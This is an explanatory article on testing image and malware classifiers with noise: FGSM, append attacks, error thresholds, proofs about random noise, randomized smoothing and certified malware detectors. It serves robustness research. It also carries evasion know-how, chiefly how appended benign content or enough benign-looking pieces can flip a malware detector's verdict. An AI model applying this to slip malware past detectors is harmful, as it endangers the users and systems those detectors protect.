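# Noise-based attack tests on image and malware classifiers, and how noise-robust training is evaluated

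## Classifiers, noise tests and error counts

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. A malware classifier does the same for files, usually with only two classes, malicious and benign. The classifiers discussed here are mostly neural networks, which engineers fit to labelled examples instead of writing rules. A noise-based attack, whether a test or a real attack, changes a classifier's output using content that has no bearing on the right answer: random values, values computed for the purpose, or irrelevant material attached to a file. High accuracy on ordinary examples gives little assurance about such inputs, so researchers test them separately, and some have proposed training methods meant to make networks less sensitive to noise. Whether such a method works depends a good deal on how the tester counts errors.

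### From pixels to a verdict

A grey-scale image reaches the network as a list of numbers, one per pixel. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 of them. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the whole image, so it responds to a pattern wherever the pattern occurs. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the raw scores z into values that behave like probabilities:

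p(class i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The K values lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. With three classes and raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The predicted class is the first, with a confidence of 0.936.

Training usually means lowering the cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p(correct class). The loss is 0.07 when a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.936 and 4.6 when it gives it 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A detector with two classes needs only one output, y\*, the estimated probability of malware. Saxe and Berlin (2015), in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, write its loss as −[y log y\* + (1 − y) log(1 − y\*)], where y is 1 for malware and 0 for a benign file.

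This loss does not cover inputs that belong to no class. Softmax only compares the raw scores with one another, and its ten outputs must sum to 1, so they cannot all be small even when the image is television static. The best outcome would be a near-even split, about 0.1 for each digit, but ordinary training contains no static and therefore never rewards that split. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that models built largely from linear parts produce more extreme scores the farther an input lies from the training data, which makes an uneven split more likely. Tripling the three raw scores above, to 15, 6 and 3, raises the confidence from 0.936 to 0.9999, though the input is no more like a member of the first class. A network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class can give a "no" for every class, which softmax over the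 real classes cannot do.

### Two ways to read a file

A program file is a string of bytes, each with a value from 0 to 255, and one family of malware classifiers takes these raw bytes as input. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known member, MalConv, in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. It processes a Windows program as a sequence of about two million steps. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), MalConv pads files shorter than 2 MB and cuts longer ones to 2 MB. It then replaces each byte with eight learned numbers, runs 128 filters over windows of 500 bytes, and keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, so at most 128 windows contribute to the output. The output is a probability of malware, and in the version that *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes, a file at or above 0.5 is classified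 as malware. For scripts such as JavaScript, which are text, the input units are characters instead of bytes.

*Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces a line of models from MalConv, which is nine years old, through networks whose memory use stays constant even for very long files, to Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

The other kind of malware classifier turns the file into a picture, called a byteplot. Nataraj and colleagues introduced the technique in 2011 in *Malware Images*, after noticing that files from the same malware family look alike when drawn this way. They reported 98% accuracy in sorting 9,458 samples into 25 families. That figure is old and measures family classification rather than malware detection, but *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) still calls the rendering standard. In *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*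 (2025), byte value 0 becomes a black pixel and 255 a white one, and the pixels fill the image from left to right and top to bottom. Some researchers let the width depend on the file size and then resize the picture. Others fix the dimensions. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026), for example, uses the first 50,176 bytes of each file (224 × 224) and pads shorter files with zeros.

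The image adds relations between bytes that the file does not have. At a width of 224, bytes 224 and 225 are neighbours in the file but land at opposite edges of the image, while bytes 1 and 225 become vertical neighbours. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) warns that these artificial breaks may make a convolutional network lose information, since it works on local structure. Brightness is also a problem because it implies that byte value 116 is "close" to 117, and that closeness means nothing in machine code. Raff and colleagues gave MalConv learned numbers for each byte value for this reason.

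If a classifier trims files at 50,176 bytes, anything a tester adds after that point never reaches the network, so an unchanged verdict is not evidence of robustness. If the classifier instead resizes the image made from the file, added content leaves fewer pixels for the original content.

Some malware detectors use features chosen by engineers instead of a file's raw bytes. Saxe and Berlin's network received 1,024 numerical features per file, including counts of imported functions. *Adversarial EXEmples*, a 2020 survey, recommends a detector of this kind, with 2,381 features, as a baseline for byte-based networks.

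### Four kinds of noise test

The simplest test is additive noise, in which the tester adds a random value to every pixel of a real image, often from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A picture of a 4 still shows a 4 after this change, so any other label is an error. This is mainly a test for images, because randomly changing a program's bytes would tend to break the program. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says more generally in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that altered program files have to respect the constraints of the application.

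In a pure-noise test, the tester gives the network random noise the size of a normal input, with no real image underneath, and records whether the network assigns it to a class. Goodfellow and colleagues call such inputs "rubbish class" examples.

Malware allows a test with no close equivalent for images, the append attack, in which the tester adds benign or random content to a malicious file and leaves the malicious part intact. *The Innocent Until Proven Guilty Learning Framework Helps Overcome Benign Append Attacks*, from Palo Alto Networks, which sells malware detection, treats content added at the end, front or middle of a file as one problem. The altered file is as dangerous as before, so a correct classifier's output would not change. Real classifiers' outputs may change because they have learned features that indicate a benign file as well as features that indicate a malicious one.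 Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe an Android detector in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that had the address play.google.com among its five most telling features for the benign class, because the benign training apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese markets.

The fourth kind uses noise that the tester computes. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest version:

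x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss on the correct class. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The tester then clips the result to the valid pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. To make the classifier choose a particular class t, the tester computes the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions.

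A linear score w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight, is the clearest example of why such a small change can have such a large effect. Shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. If ε is 0.01, a hundredth of the brightness range, and m is 0.1, the score rises by about 0.8 for an image with 784 values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, it rises by about 150, although each value still changes by only 0.01. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, and its expected effect on the score is zero.

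Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for FGSM to fool them, and their test results supported this. They tested 2014 networks on MNIST images with ε = 0.25, which adds visible noise but leaves the digits readable. A simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the images wrong, and a deeper "maxout" network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Newer attacks, several of which NIST lists, repeat the step many times. NIST also observes that the field has a record of defences that passed weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Surviving a single FGSM step is therefore weak evidence of robustness today.

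| Test | What the tester must know about the classifier | Error it provokes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | Nothing | Wrong class for a real input |
| Pure-noise input | The input size | False positive |
| Append attack | Nothing | False negative: malware passes as benign |
| FGSM | Weights and loss, or a stand-in for them | Either, as the tester chooses |

The middle column corresponds to NIST's distinction between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or none and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between. A black-box attack is harder when the results include only the final verdict and not confidence scores. Computing a gradient requires white-box access, but a black-box tester can estimate the gradient from many queries or compute one on a substitute network.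 Noise made with the substitute often works on the target too.

*Robustness of Image-based Malware Detection against Adversarial Attacks*, from Florida International University, combined different kinds of noise tests. It used two append tests and two tests that apply FGSM to random or benign bytes, and ran them under both white-box and black-box conditions.

### False alarms, misses and the threshold

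For a malware detector, the true-positive rate is the share of malicious files that it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share that it misses; the two add up to 100%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that it flags. All three rates depend on the decision threshold, the confidence above which the detector flags a file. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more malware through. A detection rate is not informative without the FPR, since a detector that flags every file detects 100% of malware.

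Even a small false-positive rate (FPR) can produce many false alarms. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% raises 1,000 false alarms when it scans one million benign files. If the scan also includes 100 malicious files and the detector catches 95 of them, more than 90% of its alarms are false. Arp and colleagues give the same warning, using a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% FPR. With one malicious file per hundred benign ones, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct detections.

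This is why malware studies fix the FPR first, choose the threshold that yields it, and then report detection. Saxe and Berlin fixed it at 0.1%. Their customers' computers each ran about five previously unseen programs a day, so 0.1% meant about five false alarms a day per thousand machines, which a security team can handle. At that FPR, the network detected 95.2% of the malware in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test files come from the same pool. When they trained it on files compiled before 31 July 2014 and tested it on later ones, detection fell to 67.7%. Raising the FPR to 1% increased detection on the later files to nearly 100%. These figures are from 2015 and don't describe any current product, but they show how much the same network's detection rate can change with the threshold.

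The error count depends even more clearly on the threshold when the inputs are pure noise. If the tester sets no threshold and takes the top class, every noise image automatically counts as a false positive. Goodfellow and colleagues counted an error only when the classifier gave some class a probability above 0.5. Studies of unfamiliar images often reverse the malware convention of fixing the false positive rate and reporting the detection rate. They set the threshold so that 95% of genuine inputs are accepted, then report the resulting false positive rate (FPR95).

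The threshold also has to come from data other than the test set. Arp and colleagues list tuning it on test data among ten common pitfalls in security research, and each of the 30 papers they examined had at least three of them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a methods guide published in August 2026, still refers researchers to that list before they design an experiment.

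### The baseline network

A baseline network is the conventionally trained network with which a tester compares a noise-robust one. Without a baseline, a tester can't tell whether noise-robust training has made a network less vulnerable. For example, a new training method might yield a detector whose verdict flips to benign in 5% of append trials. The method has cut failures tenfold if a conventional network trained on the same files flips in 50% of trials, but it has made things slightly worse if the conventional network flips in 4%.

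A baseline figure taken from another paper is of little use. Raff and colleagues point out that accuracy figures in malware research are not comparable across papers, because the datasets and labelling procedures differ. For example, models trained on the usual public collection, whose benign files came from a clean Windows installation, had learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign", and did not generalise to other files. The baseline has to be run on the same data, and it should be a credible alternative. When Arp and colleagues re-examined VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerable code, a simple linear classifier did better on the same dataset.

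Ideally, the two networks differ only in what is being tested. For instance, *Innocent Until Proven Guilty (IUPG)* (Kutt, Hewlett and colleagues, 2021) compares networks trained with its prototype-based method with networks trained with cross-entropy. The two networks must also have the same false-positive rate on clean files, because a detector with a lower threshold will resist append attacks better merely by labeling more files of all kinds as malware.

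## What can be proved about random noise

A proof can cover every input of a given kind, whereas a comparison with a baseline network covers only the inputs tested. However, a proof applies only to classifiers that meet its assumptions. Most of the proofs about noise date from 2016 to 2024. Their mathematics still holds, but the measurements published with them describe older networks.

In these proofs, an image with d values is a point in d-dimensional space, and the decision boundary is the surface where two classes have equal scores. The size of a change to the image is the length of that change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, adding 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit is a change of length 2.8.

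### Why random noise has to be larger

With a linear score, the effects of random noise mostly cancel out, while those of noise computed from the weights add up. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated how much larger random noise must be to change the classification. They began with a flat decision boundary. The shortest change that alters the classification has length r and is perpendicular to the boundary, whereas a random change is mostly parallel to it. In d dimensions, the squared entries of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average, and only about 1/√d of a random step is perpendicular to the boundary. The step must therefore be about √d times as long as r. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

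The theorem gives a range around √d, which is wide for a single random direction. With two classes and the constants that Fawzi and colleagues use in their plots, the required length is between 0.31 and 33 times √d · r with a probability of at least 70%. The upper end is so high because a random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary.

The range narrows if the attacker draws m random directions and then looks for the shortest harmful combination of them. The required length is then about √(d/m) · r, with constants close to 1 once m reaches about 250. If m is 1% of d, the factor √(d/m) is only 10, so noise that is almost entirely random, with a small computed element, can be nearly as dangerous as fully computed noise.

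Neural networks have curved boundaries, and a boundary that bends towards the image could be much closer in random directions than this calculation suggests. Fawzi and colleagues therefore limit the curvature, which they measure by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it. When m is 1% of d, the ball's radius must be at least about 500 times r. For a single random direction, the required radius grows in proportion to d, which is a very strict condition for a large image.

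Curvature in so many dimensions is hard to measure, so the researchers plotted two-dimensional slices instead. The boundaries in the slices looked nearly flat except where two of them met. The researchers also checked the predicted lengths on 1,000 images per network, using LeNet (a small early convolutional network) and two larger VGG networks. On average, the measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The smallest m tested was 1% of d, so these measurements support the formula for partly random noise better than the one for a single random direction.

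### From an error rate to a distance

A tester can also run this geometry backwards and estimate r from the errors that noise causes. Suppose the tester makes many copies of one image, adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to every value, and finds that the classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points at it matters. That part is itself Gaussian with scale σ, whatever the number of dimensions, and an error occurs when it exceeds r. Hence

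r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with an error rate of μ = 1% on noisy copies and σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 away from the clean image. The typical length of the noise is σ√d, where d is the number of values in the image. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, so the typical length is 5.54. A classifier that gets 99% of the noisy copies right thus has an error less than a twentieth as far from the clean image as a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary.

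Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise scale that produced 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats small gradient steps. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The largest departures came from a network with adversarial training (training on examples that carry computed noise), whose errors were farther away than predicted.

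An individual image can still depart from the pattern. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the poodle boundary. A search aimed at the poodle class found an error at 0.189, but a search for any wrong class found one at 0.024. The distance estimated from one kind of error is therefore not a lower limit on the distance to the nearest error.

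A second result in the same paper, which follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the classifier. If at least a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With the numbers above, that distance is 0.23. For a given noise level, a training method can raise this limit only by lowering the error rate in noise. The result applies only to the noisy copies and does not limit how far the clean image is from an error.

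Ford and colleagues draw a practical test from this. A claimed defence against computed noise deserves suspicion if it doesn't also improve accuracy in random noise. They tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the image, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. One known exception to the test is an adversarially trained MNIST network, which withstood small computed changes better than an ordinary network but did no better in random noise. Its boundary is too far from flat for the formula to apply.

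### How a vulnerable classifier can look stable

The test works less well in the other direction, since a network can pass a noise test while an error lies very close. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how often random noise would find such an error. Suppose again that the boundary is flat near the image, at distance r, and that the tester draws a change at random from all those no longer than s. The chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

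½ (1 − r²/s²)^(d/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, this limit is about 3 in 10²⁸ for noise up to five times as long as r, and about one in ten million at ten times r. At 24 times r, the ratio in Ford and colleagues' example, it rises to 3%, which is consistent with their error rate of 1%. The two papers therefore agree. Because they consider different noise lengths relative to r, one treats errors in noise as a useful signal and the other stresses how rarely noise causes errors.

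Sutton and colleagues use a simple model to show how an accurate classifier can have its boundary so close to most of its data. The two classes fill two balls of radius 1, with centres a distance of 2r apart, and the boundary is the plane halfway between them. If r is 0.05, the balls overlap almost completely in two or three dimensions. But in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so nearly all points of each class are about r from the boundary, on the correct side. With 10,000 dimensions and points spread evenly through the balls, the classifier gets at most about two points in a million wrong. A change slightly longer than r, in the right direction, would still flip the classification of most points. In this model, a computed change that flips one point by a clear margin will usually flip others of the same class too.

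This result depends on the small gap between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also analysed two half-balls whose flat faces touch at the boundary, leaving no gap. In that case, the chance that random noise changes a verdict does not shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Random testing would therefore expose the classifier's weakness, but would miss it if there were even a slight gap.

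They then tested real networks, training a small convolutional network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random changes at several lengths and counted the image as a failure if any of the 2,000 altered the network's classification. The failure rate was 0.17% at up to twice the length of the successful attack, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. With a pre-trained ResNet50 on ImageNet, where d is about 50 times larger, only 2.5% of the images failed at ten times the attack's length.

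These results support the general claim, but not the use of the formula to predict rates. For noise ten times as long as r, the formula gives a chance of one in ten million per draw, so 2,000 draws should expose at most one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000. The experiment exposed two in five. This may be because the boundaries bend towards the images, or because the gradient attack missed closer errors, in which case the noise was more than ten times as long as the true r.

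If noise seldom reaches the nearby errors, adding it during training may not remove them. Sutton and colleagues concluded from tests on CIFAR-10 that training with even large random noise did not significantly reduce the networks' susceptibility to computed attacks, and that it lowered accuracy considerably. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, however, noise training raised both the noise scale that a network tolerated and the distance to its nearest error. It raised the noise scale more than adversarial training did, but the distance less. They also found that networks do not learn to handle noise completely. One trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of test images in the same noise.

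The two groups used different networks, and Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tasks had two classes instead of ten, so the size of the benefit may well depend on the setting. Neither set of experiments gives a reason to prefer noise training to adversarial training for defending against computed noise. A claim that a noise-robust network is less vulnerable therefore needs separate evidence for gains in random noise and gains against attacks.

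### Confidence far from the training data

Pure-noise inputs raise a different problem, because they have no correct class and no real image nearby. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that nearly linear models give more extreme scores far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks. A ReLU is a common non-linear function between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

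The proof works by multiplying almost any input x by a growing number α, which moves the input away from the origin in a straight line.

1. Each ReLU is either off or passing its input through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides.
2. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it can't come back. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
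3. Inside that last region, the raw score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. Unless two classes tie exactly, one has the largest v_k · x, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax depends on these leads, so the confidence in the leading class approaches 1.

Tripling the raw scores in the earlier softmax example had the same effect, but here α can grow without limit. The only condition on the network is that no two classes have identical weights v_k in a region, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect identical weights. Hein and colleagues point out that softening the softmax by dividing all the raw scores by a constant does not help, since the leads still grow without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the confidence on these inputs is high.

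Pixels have a maximum brightness and a byte cannot exceed 255, so an input to an image or malware classifier cannot move arbitrarily far along a ray. The theorem alone therefore does not show that a network will be confident on ordinary television static.

Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by an increasing factor α until a conventionally trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid because they had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers cut these values back to the range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. The networks were therefore also highly confident on valid images made from noise, which the theorem does not guarantee.

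They repeated the measurement with networks trained to spread their confidence evenly over the classes on noise images, including noise that an attack had adjusted to raise the confidence. The median α rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. The theorem still applies because these are ReLU networks, so training can only push the confident region farther out.

A guaranteed repair has to change the network itself. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. An ordinary extra class doesn't solve the problem, because its score also grows in proportion to α and a real class may grow faster. Their method, PreLoad, computes the extra score from the squares of the last layer's features, multiplied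 by positive weights:

score of the extra class = w · G(x)² + b

Here G(x) is the list of features from which the network also computes its ordinary scores. If the features grow in proportion to α, the ordinary scores grow at most like α and the extra score grows like α². For a ReLU network, the extra class therefore ends up with the highest score along almost every ray. For other networks, the guarantee is only that confidence in a real class cannot approach 1, though it might settle at a high value below 1.

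PreLoad learns the extra class from 300,000 images unrelated to the task. Rashid and colleagues compared it with standard networks and with an ordinary extra class trained on unrelated images, measuring FPR95 on noise multiplied by 10,000. On all five datasets, FPR95 was 0% for PreLoad and at least 99.4% for the standard networks. Results for the ordinary extra class varied greatly between training runs.

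On inputs within the normal range, however, PreLoad and the ordinary extra class performed similarly. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images and noise, the FPR95 for CIFAR-10 was 51.1% for the standard network, 6.0% for PreLoad and 5.7% for the ordinary extra class. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 77.2%, 25.9% and 27.5%. The large improvement over the standard network seems to come from training on unrelated images, and the proof adds little for inputs that a camera could produce.

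Some newer architectures avoid the problem without an extra class. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which rescales each input's features to a standard size, keeps the scores bounded, so the argument along a ray does not apply. Transformers normally use layer normalisation. Bounded scores can still produce a confidence of 0.99 on noise, so these networks need as much testing as any others.

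### A vote over noisy copies

Random noise can also be part of the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from any existing classifier, which they call the base classifier. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to many copies of it, runs each copy through the base classifier, and returns the most common class.

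Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and pB the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed verdict is the same for every change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The certified radius R is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58 when σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01.

The derivation is easiest with two classes. When an attacker moves the image by a change of length L, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier except that it assigns the winning class to a share pA of the original cloud. It then looks for the worst base classifier that fits this description, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves. A standard argument from statistics shows that this worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. The boundary lies at a distance of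 σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is Ford and colleagues' formula again, with 1 − pA as the error rate. After the move, the winning class still gets a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − L/σ)

of the votes. This is more than half as long as L is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), and every other base classifier does at least as well. With two classes pB is 1 − pA, and the general formula gives the same value.

The formula also gives the largest radius that pA and pB alone can guarantee, because for any change longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed prediction would change. A particular network may be stable well beyond R, but proving that would take more information than the votes provide.

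The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies. The base network may misclassify an input at distance 0.01 from an image and still classify 99% of the image's noisy copies correctly. The smoothed classifier is then certified up to a distance of 0.58, but the base network on its own is as easy to attack as before. Training with noise therefore gives no certificate without the vote.

In practice nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for pA with 99.9% confidence. They set pB to 1 minus that limit, which is safe but can understate the radius. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.6 and a true pB of 0.1, the formula gives 0.19, but setting pB to 0.4 gives only 0.06. If the lower limit for pA is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

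The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies the same class, the largest radius this procedure can certify is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the researchers' hardware. Returning a verdict without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker who cannot change the verdict may try to make the vote close enough to force an abstention.

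Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certificate at least that large. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images as the base classifier. For each radius, they report the noise scale that worked best:

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
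| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but destroys detail that the base classifier needs, so accuracy falls even without an attack. The radii are also small. A change of length 1.0 can alter 100 pixel values by 25 brightness levels out of 255, or 1,000 values by 8. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of length 0.5 moves each value by about a third of one level. By comparison, the FGSM test on MNIST with ε = 0.25 can make a change of length 7.

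At the time, smoothing was the only method that had produced certificates for full-size ImageNet pictures. The figures come from a 2019 network and don't indicate what a current one could certify. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several later improvements. Some researchers used adversarial training for the base classifier, which gave larger certified radii. Others chose σ to maximise the radius, or developed certificates for regions that aren't balls.

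Sutton and colleagues object that, with defences based on random noise, the number of samples needed to find even one misclassified copy near a vulnerable image may grow exponentially with d. This is a serious problem for anyone who samples noise around an ordinary network and infers that no errors are close. The objection is weaker against Cohen and colleagues' method, which does not require finding an error, only a good estimate of how the vote splits. The number of copies required for that estimate does not depend on d. The rarity of errors in noise even helps the smoothed classifier, because it keeps pA high.

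Smoothing also gives noise training a clearer purpose. A network trained only on clean images may misclassify the noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on images with noise of the same σ that they use in the vote.

### Certificates for malware detectors

Gaussian smoothing does not carry over well to files. Byte values do not form a meaningful scale, and Euclidean distance is undefined between files of different lengths. Treating the file as a byteplot makes the calculation possible, but the certified radius is too small to be very useful. For example, 1,000 bytes would be a small amount to append to a file. If a tester fills 1,000 bytes of zero padding with random values, the file moves a Euclidean distance of about 18 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is six times the largest radius in the table above.

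Malware researchers have therefore replaced the added noise with operations that suit files. RS-Del makes shortened copies of a file by deleting bytes at random, then takes a vote over the classifier's labels for those copies. Its certificate measures an attack by the number of bytes the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces.

For an append attack, which only inserts bytes, a simple version of the guarantee takes a few lines. Suppose each byte has an independent chance q of deletion, and a share pA of the shortened copies of the original file get the verdict "malware". A tester now adds k bytes. The chance that the deletion removes all k of them is q^k, and in those cases the remainder is just what a shortened copy of the original would have been. The share of votes for malware is therefore at least

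q^k · pA

and the verdict cannot change while this is above one half. With pA = 0.99, deleting 99% of the bytes certifies an append of up to 67 bytes, and deleting 99.9% certifies up to 682. To cover an append of 100,000 bytes, the detector would have to keep only about seven bytes in every million, which leaves almost nothing to classify.

The limit is the same whether the added bytes are random or carefully chosen, because it must allow for the worst case, in which the base classifier outputs "benign" whenever any added byte remains after the deletion.

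DRSM and detectors by Gibert and colleagues instead take a vote over pieces of the file. The base classifier processes one piece at a time, so content in one place can affect only the votes of the pieces that contain it. This vote needs no random sampling, so its guarantee is exact rather than holding with 99.9% confidence.

The margin of such a vote determines how much a file can change without affecting the verdict. Suppose a file fills exactly 40 pieces of 4,096 bytes, of which 34 get the verdict "malware" and 6 "benign", a margin of 28 votes. Rewriting a piece can switch its vote, which reduces the margin by two, so the verdict stays the same after any changes confined to 13 pieces. An added piece can contribute at most one vote for "benign", so the verdict also stays the same after adding 27 pieces, about 110,000 bytes, whatever they contain.

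This is far more than random deletion certifies in the example above, but the amount is fixed, and an attacker can often append more. In the example, adding 29 pieces that all look benign reverses the vote. The margin also tends to be smaller for a short file, which has fewer pieces to vote. A detector that reads only a fixed number of bytes limits how much appended content it reads, although a short malicious file may leave a lot of room before the cut-off.

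An append larger than the certified size may still leave the verdict unchanged, but only a test on the actual detector can show whether it does, because the certificate does not cover appends of that size.

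## Experiments with noise added to images

To test an image classifier on more noise than a certificate can cover, researchers add noise to labelled test images and count the errors. The number of errors depends at least as much on the kind of noise as on the amount, and a network trained to handle one kind often fails on another.

### How testers make and scale the noise

The standard deviation σ sets the scale of Gaussian noise. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, about two-thirds of the values move by less than 0.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) note in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that cameras can produce such noise in low light.

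Shot noise exists because light arrives in separate photons. Suppose a pixel of brightness x receives λx photons on average. The number that arrives, N, follows a Poisson distribution, and the recorded brightness is N/λ, which has a standard deviation of √(x/λ). A smaller λ means fewer photons and more noise. With λ = 100, the standard deviation is 0.07 for a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) and 0.02 for a dark one (x = 0.05).

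Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, turns a share p of the pixel values fully dark or fully bright. Uniform noise shifts each value by a random amount between −ε and ε.

Because σ, λ, p and ε measure different things, setting them to the same value does not add the same amount of noise. On a mid-grey image, impulse noise with p = 0.1 changes the pixels about as much, in L2 norm, as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.16. Uniform noise with ε = 0.1 changes them only as much as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06.

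### Patterns from computer graphics

In all four kinds, each pixel's noise is drawn independently of its neighbours'. Procedural noise, which graphics programmers use to generate textures such as smoke, instead gives neighbouring pixels related values. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) used such patterns to test image classifiers in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*.

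The main example is Perlin noise. The tester lays a grid over the image and gives each grid point a slope in a random direction. Each pixel's value is a smooth blend of the slopes at the four grid points around it. The tester adds up one to four such layers, each on a grid twice as fine as the last, and passes the sum through a sine function, which turns gradual variation into distinct bands. Only four numbers control the result: the horizontal and vertical spacing of the grid, the number of layers and the frequency of the sine. The experiments also tested Gabor noise, which scatters copies of a small striped patch over the image.

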